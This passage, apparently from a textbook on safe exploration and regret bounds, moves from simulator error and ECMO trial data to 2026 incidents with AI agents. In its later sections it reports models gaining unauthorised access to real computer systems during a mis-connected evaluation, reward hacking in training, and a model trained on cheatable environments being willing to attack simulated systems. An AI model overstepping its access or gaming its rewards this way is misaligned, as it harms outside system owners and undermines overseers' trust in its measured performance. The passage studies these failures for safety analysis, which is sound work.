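Such data can be misleading, as the Harvard hospitals' own records show. Of 13 infants with severe disease in 1982 and 1983, 11 (85 percent) died. In the trial, only 4 of the 10 infants on conventional treatment died. If the true death rate had still been 85 percent, the chance of four or fewer deaths would have been less than 1 in 700. The small number of records, better care or a different mix of patients could each have contributed to the difference.

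If those records had been used in place of a comparison group, ECMO's estimated benefit would have been about 81 percentage points instead of 37. ECMO did better in both comparisons, but a treatment with a smaller real advantage could have looked good only because the records were wrong.

A simulator allows an algorithm to make any number of mistakes without hurting anyone, but its errors limit what the algorithm can learn. Suppose a simulator gives each arm's average reward to within e of the truth. The arm that looks best in the simulator can then be up to 2e worse than the real best arm. If the designer deploys it without further learning, regret can reach

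2eT,

which is linear in T. With e = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, this is 200. To guarantee a regret below 16, every average would have to be accurate to within 0.0008.

More simulated practice can't correct this error, because it would only make the learner more certain of incorrect estimates. Learning after deployment can correct it, but brings back some of the early losses. A compromise is to use the simulator only to remove arms that look more than 2e worse than the best one. If three of the ten arms remain, the lower bound falls from 16 to about 9. But if the real error is larger than the designer believes, the best arm may be removed, which would make regret linear again.

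In problems with states, small errors can add up within an episode. If the simulator gets the next state wrong with probability 0.001 at each step, a 50-step episode has about a 5 percent chance of diverging from what would really happen. Omitted hazards are more dangerous. If the simulator leaves out a fault that destroys a robot once in 1,000 uses, even a billion simulated uses won't reveal it, and the learner may rely on the action that triggers it.

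A designer who can't rule out such errors should treat the first real rounds as exploration, even if the learner has finished training. The bound from the simulator no longer applies to those rounds, so something else has to limit early harm, such as a baseline or a mentor.

### AI agents with access to real systems

Developers of AI agents face the same problem on a larger scale when they train agents by reinforcement learning on many tasks, some of which involve computer systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of this work after safety problems. Neither company claimed a regret theorem for these systems in its published accounts, so the evidence concerns practical safeguards, not the accuracy of any bound.

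In training, an agent's results change its later behaviour, so its mistakes are part of learning. In an evaluation, testers measure what a model does without training it further, so any harm it causes, though real, isn't regret from exploration.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes evaluations in which some of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated. According to Anthropic's preliminary analysis, the models may have interpreted evidence of a real connection in a way that let them keep believing this. A safety argument that assumed a closed simulator would have failed at the seventh step.

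The same post describes separate problems in training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of one model's training after seeing signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without completing the task as intended. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use. After the evaluation incidents, it also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them.

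Reward hacking makes measured regret unreliable. A model that fools its grader collects high rewards, so its regret looks low while its behaviour gets worse. To study the effect, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In tests, this model was willing to attack simulated systems to succeed at its task. The same model before that training, and several public models, misbehaved less. This supports Anthropic's suspicion that flawed training contributed to the incidents, but doesn't prove it.

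Anthropic could undo the February problem by restoring an earlier saved version of the model, but that wouldn't reverse anything the model had done to someone else's computer. The fifth step therefore has different answers for the model and for outsiders.

OpenAI's measures also covered training and evaluation. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause and new security rules in August. OpenAI wrote that many training and evaluation workloads would remain paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety work.

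One way to organise such evidence is a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A regret bound could form part of a safety case if its assumptions held. For agents with access to real systems, that would require a reward that reflects harm to outsiders and a credible limit on the damage a single action could do.

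Testing before release can't yet fill this gap. In a later account of the evaluation incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not shown how severe the models' misbehaviour could be. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.
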